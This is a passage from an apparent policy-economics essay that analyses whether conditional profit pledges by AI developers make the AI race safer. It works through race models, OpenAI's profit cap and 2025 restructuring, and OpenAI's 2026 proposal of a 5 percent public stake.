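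Firms will not join just because the race becomes safer. Bova and colleagues suggest a conditional pledge that needs every competitor's signature, so each firm compares just two situations, one where all have signed and one where none have. It joins if its expected payoff is at least as high in the first. Their formulas give these results for the typical case:

| Share of the prize pledged | Disaster risk, *d* = 0.2 | Expected payoff, *d* = 0.2 | Disaster risk, *d* = 0.5 | Expected payoff, *d* = 0.5 |
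|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 0.578 | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| 10 percent | 21.2% | 0.595 | 21.8% | 0.567 |
| 50 percent | 13.2% | 0.672 | 15.7% | 0.527 |
| All | 0% | 0.800 | 0% | 0.500 |

Firms that value a donated dollar at 80 cents gain from every pledge in the table, and gain most by pledging everything. A full pledge removes any reason to overtake, so no firm cuts safety or loses the prize to a disaster. Firms that value a donated dollar at 50 cents should refuse all three pledges, even though each would make the race safer.

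A full pledge always gives each firm 1 − *d*, so firms should accept it if 1 − *d* is at least what they expect to get without a pledge. In the typical case, *d* can be at most 0.42, which means a firm must value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more.

A firm doesn't have to care as much about the causes its donations would fund to sign a pledge when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the formulas give a 45 percent risk of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.33 without a pledge, so a firm that values donations at 33 cents on the dollar would accept a full pledge. Higher enmity has the same effect, as does a lower *μ*, which brings the firms closer together in skill.

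These results support very large pledges much more strongly than they support the Windfall Clause that O'Keefe and colleagues drafted. Under their illustrative brackets, a firm with a $5 trillion profit would give away just under a tenth of it. The relevant row is therefore the 10 percent one, where even firms that like the causes reduce the risk by less than two percentage points.

### Who values the donated money

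Shareholders who want only profit would value the donations at nothing, so *d* would be 1. The winner's payoff is then (1 − *τ*)*s* and the loser's is (1 − *τ*)(1 − *e*)*s*. Both have shrunk by the same proportion, so the second firm is just as tempted to overtake as before, and the race is no safer even though every firm is poorer. In this model, all of the safety benefit comes from losing firms valuing the winner's donations to good causes.

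That conclusion partly reflects an assumption that a loser benefits less from a rival's success when the rival gives money away. But a losing firm might benefit mainly from cheap AI services or from living in a world without a disaster, and neither depends on how much profit the winner keeps. The loser would then get (1 − *e*)*s* whatever the winner pledged. In the typical case, a pledge of half the prize would make winning and losing equally attractive, so nobody would cut safety. Each firm would get 0.5, even if it cared nothing for the causes. Two such firms should refuse, because they expect 0.578 without a pledge, but five should sign, because they expect only 0.33. So purely selfish firms might have a reason to sign, but only in a fairly dangerous race.

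The model also assumes that the winner and the losers value the donations equally. Larks disputes this in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*. A founder who owns 10 percent of a company can normally spend about 10 percent of its profits. If the company pledges half its profits and the founder picks the causes, the founder has 5 percent to spend on anything and another 50 percent to spend on causes, including political ones. Winning then gives the founder more power than it would without the pledge. Rival chief executives face a competitor spending trillions on goals they may hate, and they lose part of the return on any index funds they own.

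Suppose firms pledge half the prize, the winner values the donations at 90 cents on the dollar because it controls them, and the losers value them at 10 cents. Under the payoff formulas, effective enmity then rises from 0.5 to 0.68, and the risk of disaster rises from 23 percent to 30 percent. The same pledge cut the risk to 13 percent when everyone valued the donations at 80 cents.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the firm pay a separate distributor, which would take most of this power away from the winner. Larks, replying to a reader who made this point, expected managers to have a lot of discretion over how to set up the distributor. The company's board probably would not constrain them much, since many start-up boards are full of the founder's friends or have less voting power than the founder.

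Larks suggests that all firms name the same recipients in advance, for example by promising equal cash payments to everyone on Earth. The same money would then go to the same people whichever firm won. This seems right, but it has a drawback. Founders may value a donation less when they cannot choose where it goes, which would raise *d* and make them less willing to sign. The pledge that founders find most attractive may therefore be the one that most intensifies the race.

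Under the "good cartel" idea from the first section, joint pledges act as insurance against losing the race. If four equally strong firms compete for a prize of 1,000 and the winner gives 100 to the shareholders of the three losers, each firm expects to pay 25 and receive 25. Its average return is unchanged, but its shareholders get something if it loses. This might appeal to cautious shareholders even if they had no interest in charity.

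But a windfall pledge sends the 100 to other people. Each firm still expects to pay 25, and its shareholders get nothing back if it loses, so the pledge doesn't insure them. They benefit only if it prevents a disaster or a political backlash, or if they care about the recipients. Many shareholders don't need this insurance anyway, because they own index funds that hold shares in several of the competitors. Firms could insure their shareholders by paying rivals' investors directly, but Larks thinks this would probably break antitrust law.

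Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how much stronger the incentive is when the money goes to the rival. Two players each decide whether to deploy an advanced AI first. Deployment costs *I*, the AI is safe with probability *π*, and the second player receives a share *S* of its value. A catastrophe costs both players the same amount, *D*, whoever causes it. *D* therefore drops out when a player compares going first with going second, and a player wants to deploy first once the AI's value exceeds

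*V* = *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

Giving the rival a tenth of the value raises this threshold by 25 percent, which encourages waiting. If the tenth goes to outsiders whom neither player cares about, the factor 1 − 2*S* becomes 1 − *S*, and the threshold rises by only 11 percent. Tan also calculates the share that would stop the players from deploying too early for their joint good:

*S*\* = (1 − *π*)*D*/[*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*].

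If the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is twice the cost of deployment, *S*\* is 40 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as the potential catastrophe grows. Tan cites the Windfall Clause as a possible way to share the prize, but the Clause would pay humanity in general, so a losing firm would receive almost nothing.

### Whether the leader would keep its promise

Firms may sign a pledge while they are uncertain who will win, then regret it when one of them pulls ahead. Bova and colleagues compare an early clause, which firms choose before they know anyone's skill, with a late clause, which they choose afterwards. They conclude that an early pledge is credible because firms often have even more reason to join a late one.

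In the late case, the leader already knows its safety level without a pledge, *s*. The smallest pledge that makes the race completely safe is

*τ* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *ds*),

and the leader is willing to join when *d* is at most 1/(1 + *s*). Take the leader with a lead of 0.3 and a safety level of 0.6. If *d* is 0.2, a pledge of 45 percent brings complete safety and raises the leader's payoff from 0.6 to 0.91. The losers always want to join if the leader does. This is a good bargain for a leader with a rival close behind.

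A leader that is far ahead has no such reason to sign. In the typical case, the leader's advantage is at least 0.5 in about 56 percent of races. With that advantage, the leader can be completely safe without help, so donating makes it worse off if it values a donated dollar less than a dollar it keeps.

An early pledge is even harder to keep, because a pledge made before anyone knows the size of the lead must be full to guarantee complete safety. With *d* at 0.2, a leader who keeps a full pledge gets 0.8. Without the pledge it gets Δ/0.5, which is more than 0.8 whenever its lead exceeds 0.4, as it does in 64 percent of races. So in the paper's typical case, the leader would usually prefer no pledge once it saw the size of its lead.

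This conflicts with the claim by Bova and colleagues that firms rarely want to withdraw. They base it on how much firms could dislike the donations and still accept some late clause, a limit they find is usually higher than for an early clause. This is good evidence that firms could often strike a new bargain, but poor evidence that a clear leader would keep the old one. Bova and colleagues accept that the leader would want to weaken a strong early pledge, but expect it to prefer the original to no pledge.

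The pledge therefore still needs a court or some other outside force to hold the leader to it, and it faces the same difficulties with damages and early sales as the Windfall Clause. The rule that everyone must sign does not help, because if firms can leave freely, one departure cancels the contract for all of them, and the leader is the firm most likely to leave.

### When one firm goes first

The model avoids the problem of the lone signatory by requiring every firm to join. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) suggests that one firm acting alone might still improve a race. In that paper's model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. More speed gives a firm a better chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. More safety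 lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

Adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer path. If its competitors believe the commitment, they should slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off.

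Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about how much one firm can achieve. In an illustrative model of three AI developers, rivals slow only part of the way when one developer restrains itself, so risk falls much less than under a common rule. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds everyone. Both studies find that rivals slow down in response to one firm's restraint, but that firm may have to give up a lot for a modest improvement.

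A profit pledge affects the race less directly than a promise to slow down. A firm that slows down gives its rivals more time, whatever they think of its motives. But a firm may pledge to share its profits and go just as fast as before, and its pledge affects the race only if it changes how much any firm wants to win.

Bova and colleagues do not analyze a race in which only one firm signs, but their payoffs can be extended to that case. Suppose one of the two firms pledges half the prize, both firms value each donated dollar at 80 cents, and everything else is as in the typical case.

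| | Expected payoff | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm signs | 0.578 each | 22.9% |
| One firm signs | 0.574 for the signatory, 0.669 for the other | 18.5% |
| Both firms sign | 0.672 each | 13.2% |

The Chicago logic does apply here. If the signatory is ahead, its rival minds losing less, because half the prize will go to causes the rival likes. If the signatory is behind, it has less to gain by overtaking. In both cases, the leader can take more safety precautions.

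The payoffs also form an assurance problem, in which each firm prefers to sign only if the other does, but these preferences are very weak. A firm loses 0.004 by signing alone and gains about the same by joining a firm that has signed. If a firm that signs also loses even a little capital or talent, refusing is better whatever the other firm does. The model leaves out this loss because it assumes that signing doesn't change a firm's skill. With a pledge of 10 percent, refusing is slightly better even without this loss, whether or not the other firm signs.

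One firm's profit pledge could make its rivals more careful, but only if the pledge is large, the rivals believe it, and they care where the money goes. A pledge of a few percent is unlikely to change how fast any firm develops AI.

Sharing the prize would at least address a major cause of racing. In Gan's model, three developers race through a period of very fast AI progress in 18 months, while a common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, removing the contest for first place closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between these two cases. With a 25 percent risk, it closes 69 percent. Both figures assume that the contest is removed before the other causes of racing. Averaging over the order in which the causes are removed lowers them to 65 and 44 percent.

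### How the model compares with the market of 2026

Gan lists the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement, in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. That suggests at least five serious American competitors, so the five-firm version of the model is closer to reality than the typical case. Each firm should be more willing to join when there are more of them, but requiring all of them to sign gives each one a veto. OpenAI's 2026 proposal that every leading US developer give 5 percent would have the same problem. Foreign developers would either have a veto too or stay outside the contract and keep racing for the whole prize.

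Researchers disagree about whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous. The Chicago study finds that they do, but an earlier paper by its third author, Polborn (2025), describes a contest in which additional players reduce recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues also find that more teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks. The effect of the number of firms on willingness to sign is therefore less certain than the five-firm calculation suggests.

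The assumption of a single winner fits the present market badly. Several companies sell advanced AI, and Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet each earn more than 0.1 percent of world output. When there are several winners, a firm loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to cut safety and less need for a pledge to restrain it. This could change if AI begins to speed up its own development and a small lead grows quickly. Bova and colleagues leave races with several winners to future research.

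Knowledge of rivals' skill may matter most. In the typical case, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 23 percent risk of disaster if every firm knows everyone's skill, 19 percent if each knows only its own, and zero if no firm knows even its own. Firms would have much less reason to sign without the danger that this knowledge creates. Developers in 2026 have partial knowledge of their rivals' skill, since they can test each other's released products but often keep their most capable systems private.

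However, more secrecy would probably not make the real race safer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. If the shared danger is high enough, the firms can restrain each other without a government or a pledge. Hidden progress makes this harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the older model, firms choose their safety level once and never respond to each other, which seems less realistic for a race that lasts years. A profit pledge may therefore do more for safety if its signatories also let outsiders see how capable their unreleased systems are.

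## OpenAI's cap on investor profits, 2019 to 2025

In 2019 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promised to give up its largest future profits without asking any rival to do the same. It had started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations, including $137 million in cash. OpenAI (2024) later recalled that by 2019 its leaders thought building AGI would cost about $10 billion. They therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and give them to staff, and they capped what each stake could earn. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and owned all profits above the caps.

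### A hundred times the money

OpenAI (2019) announced that investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they put in. In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The nonprofit would get any of the stake's share of the profits above that amount. It would get nothing if the share came to $400 million, $2 billion if it came to $3 billion, and $49 billion if it came to $50 billion.

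TechCrunch reported worries that the change would make OpenAI like any other AI start-up. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could receive more than $10 billion before they all reached the cap. OpenAI had already said that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it owed to investors and staff.

Unlike the Windfall Clause's brackets, OpenAI's profit cap depended on how much each investor had invested, so it could take effect long before the company earned a windfall. All profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

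The cap also had no independent body to distribute the excess profits. The nonprofit that would receive the money was OpenAI's parent, so the same directors oversaw the company and looked after the public's claim on its profits. Under the 2019 rules, only directors without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. But OpenAI wrote that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

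### Lower caps for later investors

The hundredfold figure applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected the multiples to fall as the company made progress. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that year, was not part of that round. By 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. With a fivefold cap, for example, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $50 million.

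The same post cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap would double in about four years and grow about fifteenfold in 15 years.

A low cap matters much more to a late investor than the hundredfold one. In March 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest in OpenAI at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. A hundredfold return would have required OpenAI to be worth around $30 trillion, and Advisor Perspectives (2025) doubted that SoftBank could expect such a return. A fivefold cap would have stopped SoftBank's gains once OpenAI was worth about $1.5 trillion, a value that several technology companies have already passed.

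### What funders asked for

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, through notes that would later convert into shares. Hu reported in *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* that the investors could take back their money or renegotiate the price unless OpenAI removed the cap and ended the nonprofit board's control within two years.

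SoftBank made part of its 2025 investment in OpenAI conditional on a change to the capped-profit terms. Under its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank would lead an investment of up to $40 billion in two payments. The first, of $10 billion, did not depend on the change. The second would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI changed its "economic waterfall", the order in which investors and the nonprofit share profits, by about the end of 2025. Otherwise it would be only $10 billion, so keeping the old terms could have cost OpenAI $20 billion.

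OpenAI explained the change by pointing to its competitors. In December 2024 it wrote that investors needed "conventional equity" to provide the amount of capital it now required, and that it wanted terms like those of others in the field. In a May 2025 letter to employees, published by OpenAI (2025), Altman argued that the capped structure made sense when one dominant AGI effort seemed likely, but not in a world of "many great AGI companies". OpenAI, which had itself pledged to limit investor profits, was raising the objection that such pledges drive investors away from the companies that make them.

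The company's lawyers made the same case to California's attorney general ten days later. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) states that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure. It adds that rivals were spending heavily, with Meta planning up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. The lawyers were defending the restructuring and named none of these investors, but SoftBank's contract supports their account.

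### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Every owner now holds ordinary stock, with no cap on profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

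The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. The Foundation gets these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more of them the further the price is above that level. A tenfold rise over 15 years means growth of about 16.6 percent a year, and would take the company's value from $500 billion to at least $5 trillion in 2040. OpenAI promised "significant additional equity" but did not publish the formula.

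Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, warns in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. That incentive is probably weak, because the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, and delaying a risky product by a few months in the 2020s need not lower the price in 2040.

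Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health, including the search for cures, and to technical work to protect people and institutions from the risks of AI. Taylor gave no date by which the Foundation would spend the money.

At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If those rights are mainly the warrant, the Foundation's accountants valued the warrant at about as much as another 5 percent of the company. These holdings make the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).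 The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025 percent of its year-end holdings.

### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the old terms, the nonprofit held a small stake, reportedly about 2 percent, and the right to all profits above the caps. The value of that right depended on how much investors and staff could collect first. OpenAI has not published that total, but the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine put it at about $272 billion. The blogger thezvi cites this estimate in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* and thinks it was too low even when Levine made it.

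The table below treats a company's value as the total profit it will ever pay out. In the first results column, investors and staff receive the first $272 billion and the nonprofit receives the rest, ignoring the nonprofit's 2 percent stake. The next column assumes OpenAI had raised SoftBank's $40 billion under a fivefold cap, which adds $200 billion to the investors' part. In the last column, the Foundation receives 26 percent, ignoring the warrant and any later issue of shares.

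| Value of OpenAI | Old terms, $272 billion in capped claims | Old terms, $472 billion in capped claims | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $28 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $528 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,728 billion | $4,528 billion | $1,300 billion |

The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does only moderately well. If capped claims total $272 billion, the nonprofit gets the same amount under both arrangements when the company is worth about $368 billion. If they total $472 billion, the break-even value is about $638 billion. Above those values, the nonprofit would get more under the old terms, and the difference grows quickly. The warrant cannot make up that difference at very high values. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's share from 26 percent to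 at least 95 percent.

The first row also understates what the old claim was worth in 2025, because a value of $500 billion is an average over very different futures. If OpenAI had a 10 percent chance of becoming worth $5 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value would be $500 billion. With $272 billion in capped claims, the nonprofit's old right would then have an expected value of $473 billion, against $130 billion for a 26 percent stake. This is the core of the critics' case. Thezvi puts the transfer from the nonprofit to private investors at more than $250 billion and plausibly more than $500 billion. Not For Private Gain is more cautious. It says the deal would be acceptable if the stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of the old rights, but considers such a match unlikely.

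However, the critics' figures assume that the caps would have stayed fixed. If every capped claim had grown by 20 percent a year for 15 years, the total would have risen from $272 billion to about $4.2 trillion. A company worth $5 trillion in 2040 would then have left the nonprofit about $0.8 trillion under the old terms, less than the $1.3 trillion from a 26 percent stake. It is unclear whether the reported rise in the caps applied to every investor. If it did, the old terms were much better for the public only if the windfall came early or was extremely large.

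New fundraising would also have weakened the nonprofit's old claim on profits. OpenAI now expects to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and every $100 billion raised under a fivefold cap would let investors collect another $500 billion before the nonprofit received anything. OpenAI's investor documents also allowed it to reinvest all its cash instead of paying out profits, so the nonprofit could have waited decades for money above the caps. Taylor's main argument for the new terms is that they give the Foundation a direct path to large resources "before AGI arrives".

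The Foundation's shares can be diluted. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). If the Foundation still had 26 percent beforehand and bought none of the new shares, its stake fell to about 22 percent. That stake would still have been worth about $190 billion, because the company's value had risen.

### The attorneys general as enforcers

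OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with shares and a charity to run, but no control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could object to this plan. They are their states' chief legal officers and supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Windfall Clause gives the public no similar representative, because its distributor would have to sue on its own.

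Delaware's review lasted more than a year, and the state hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Foundation now appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and a committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release.

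The nonprofit's stake also grew during the talks. In January 2025 the press reported a stake of about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates as 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation. The final stake was 26 percent. The attorneys general probably deserve some of the credit, since Delaware's stated aims included fair financial treatment of the nonprofit, but critics, former employees and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing the company, were also pressuring OpenAI at the time.

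The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) protects control much better than it protects money. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before a change of control or of mission, and its executives and directors must be available to meet regularly with the state. A San Francisco court settles any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But no term sets a minimum stake for the Foundation, requires it to spend the $25 billion or describes the warrant. The state relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit.

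The Foundation's control over the company may be weaker than it looks, since almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control is "illusory", because the nonprofit has never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, though the board reinstated him after nearly all the staff supported him.

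Private citizens have had less success than the states. Musk argued in court that a 2023 investment had already removed the profit caps and betrayed the charity he had funded, according to the Daily Journal. He lost in 2026 because he had sued too late, so the jury never decided whether the promise had been broken. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* cites the case as evidence that it is hard to rely on private individuals to hold a nonprofit to its purpose.

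### Whether OpenAI needed the money or wanted the change

Competition for capital put real pressure on OpenAI. SoftBank's $20 billion condition is the best evidence, because it was a written term that the investor set for its own benefit. OpenAI's needs had also grown from about $10 billion in its 2019 estimate to hundreds of billions. A company probably could not raise such sums under a low cap while its rivals sold ordinary shares.

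But investors settled for less than they had first demanded. The October 2024 round depended on ending both the nonprofit's control and the cap. The attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit keep control, and investors kept paying. SoftBank made its last payment, $22.5 billion, in December 2025, as TechInformed reported, two months after OpenAI had confirmed that the Foundation would stay in charge. The 2024 investors had little reason to ask for a refund, as thezvi notes, because the company's value had roughly tripled. A tougher negotiator might therefore have won more money for the nonprofit too.

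The need for new capital also does not explain why OpenAI released its old investors from their caps. It could have sold uncapped shares to SoftBank while holding Microsoft and the first-round investors to the limits they had accepted. Those early investors had already paid, and lifting their caps brought in no new money from them. OpenAI, thezvi argues, gave them hundreds of billions of dollars for nothing. That is too strong, because the nonprofit exchanged its old rights for a much larger share of ordinary gains.

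Several other motives fit this part of the deal better. Altman told Fortune (2025) that the new structure would be easier to understand and would help OpenAI buy other companies. A single class of ordinary stock also suits a stock market listing, for which OpenAI filed in 2026, and is easier for staff to value. Microsoft had a strong bargaining position as OpenAI's largest backer and supplier of computing power, and in May 2025 Altman listed it among the parties still to be consulted. Reuters reported in 2024 that the restructuring would give Altman equity, but the published ownership breakdown lists no stake for him.

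OpenAI could answer that a smaller share of a much more successful company is worth more. The table allows a rough test. With $272 billion in capped claims, a $5 trillion OpenAI would have paid the nonprofit 3.6 times as much under the old terms as under the new ones, before counting the warrant. The nonprofit would therefore gain only if removing the caps made that outcome at least 3.6 times as likely. For a $1 trillion company, the figure is 2.8. Those are large improvements to expect from a change in share terms, but they are possible if the alternative was to run out of money while rivals kept spending.

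Competition for capital therefore probably explains why OpenAI stopped selling capped stakes, but not why it lifted the old caps or why the nonprofit received 26 percent rather than 40 or 50. Those terms look more like the result of bargaining in which existing investors had more power than the public. A firm conclusion would require the old schedule of caps and the warrant's formula, and Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not fully disclosed either.

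## OpenAI's 2026 proposal that every leading US developer give 5 percent

Less than a year after lifting the cap on its investors' profits, OpenAI proposed that it and its main American rivals each give 5 percent of their shares to the US government. This is the clearest real case of a pledge that depends on rivals, though it is unclear whether OpenAI would still give its shares if the others refused.

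### From a policy paper to a 5 percent stake

OpenAI published the general idea in April 2026 in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper proposed a public wealth fund, which would hold assets for the public and spend or pay out the returns. Every American citizen would have a stake, including people who own no shares, and the fund could pay returns directly to citizens. The paper left policymakers and AI companies to work out together "how best to seed the Fund". The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reported that part of the money would come from AI companies, but OpenAI did not suggest an amount.

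The Financial Times reported on July 2 that Altman had suggested a government-backed fund that would hold 5 percent of each major US AI company, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to a summary in Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*. OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) valued Anthropic's at $48.25 billion. Altman had first pitched the idea to the Trump administration in early 2025, and a person familiar with that pitch said it already involved other AI companies donating shares, according to the Miami Herald.

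The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Alaska created the fund by constitutional amendment in 1976 and first put money into it in 1977, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. The dividend varies a lot. It was $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Alaska's fund invests income from a resource the state already controlled, whereas AI companies belong to private owners. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute makes this point in Leddy's article *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Alaska also shares its dividend among fewer than a million people. If an American fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, OpenAI's gift would provide about $6 a year for each of roughly 340 million Americans,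 or about $13 with Anthropic's added.

### What the rivals and the White House answered

President Trump had welcomed the idea a month before the Financial Times report. On June 5 he told reporters that he would soon meet "all the big" AI firms to discuss the government taking shares in them. NOTUS reported in *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies* that the firms had not heard of any such meeting and that Anthropic had not yet discussed the idea with the government. Spokespeople for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, declined to comment.

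In July, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* still found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would take part. The White House did not immediately respond to the Financial Times, but Vice President JD Vance had said that Trump preferred shares to cash payments.

Anthropic's silence is the most interesting because the company had supported similar policies. It had called for national sovereign wealth funds and, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), for investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. Anthropic could support a public fund and still object to OpenAI's plan for financing it.

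As 2026 ends, no law backs the proposal and no rival has publicly accepted it. In October, the Associated Press article *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, published by Boston 25 News, still described OpenAI's fund as a proposal. By then Anthropic and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had promised shares without waiting for anyone else. In November Trump was talking about a stake in Nvidia instead. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reported that he told the New York Post it was "probably not too late".

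Congress would probably have to approve a deal with the AI developers, because no existing law covers a gift of shares in AI companies. When the government acquired 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel in 2025, it used money from the CHIPS Act, which supports chip manufacturing. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and some of them want to investigate the stakes the administration already holds. The Cato Institute counts stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

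### OpenAI's motives and the government's conflicting roles

OpenAI presents the stake as a way to give the public a share of AI's gains. Investors told Axios that it looked more like a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to please the administration. At the time, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. That dispute may explain why OpenAI returned to the plan, but it cannot have inspired it, because Altman was already pitching the plan in early 2025.

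Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) gives another motive, winning political goodwill with a small gift that costs relatively little before OpenAI's stock market listing. The timing probably saves OpenAI less than this suggests, because the owners give up the same 5 percent of the company before or after the listing.

OpenAI's motive for giving affects whether it needs its rivals to give too. If the gift wins favour only for the giver, OpenAI would do better by giving alone. If it mainly calms public anger at the whole industry, rivals would benefit without giving anything, so OpenAI has good reason to want them included.

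Critics object that the government would own part of the companies it regulates. DeHaven writes that the government already "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them." Axios notes that the government would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that government ownership could lead to Chinese-style social control.

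Equal stakes in every leading developer would answer part of this criticism. An official with shares in all of them would have less reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but would still have a reason to be lenient with the industry as a whole. The money alone may not matter much, since $42.6 billion is well under 1 percent of what the federal government spends in a year. A politician who had promised voters a yearly AI dividend would feel more pressure to keep share prices up.

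### What happens when one firm refuses

OpenAI has published no terms for its plan, so this example of how a condition might work is invented. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX are each worth $1 trillion, so giving 5 percent costs each firm's owners $50 billion. Each gift makes punitive taxes less likely, which adds $20 billion to the value of each of the five firms, including the giver. If all five give, each firm's owners gain $100 billion and give up $50 billion, leaving them $50 billion ahead. If only one firm gives, its owners give up $50 billion and gain only $20 billion, a net loss of $30 billion.

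A conditional pledge can include a minimum-participation clause, which sets how many firms must sign before the pledge binds, so that no firm risks giving alone. If the number is five, one refusal cancels every pledge, so each firm gains $50 billion by signing if the others sign too, and nothing by refusing.

But the threat to cancel is hard to believe. If Meta refused, the other four would still gain $30 billion each by going ahead without it, so they would want to rewrite the contract. If Meta expects this, it prefers to refuse and gain $80 billion at no cost. A second firm can then leave too, because the remaining three would still gain $10 billion each. The agreement settles at three members, since a third departure would leave two firms giving at a loss and end the pledge.

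The economist Scott Barrett found this pattern in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No court can force a country to stay in a treaty, so the treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett showed that such a treaty can keep many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries achieve separately. The same thing happens in the five-firm example when the benefit of each gift changes.

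| Benefit of each gift to every firm | Firms that stay in | Gain to each member | Gain to each firm if all five gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | 5 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $20 billion | 3 | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| $30 billion | 2 | $10 billion | $100 billion |

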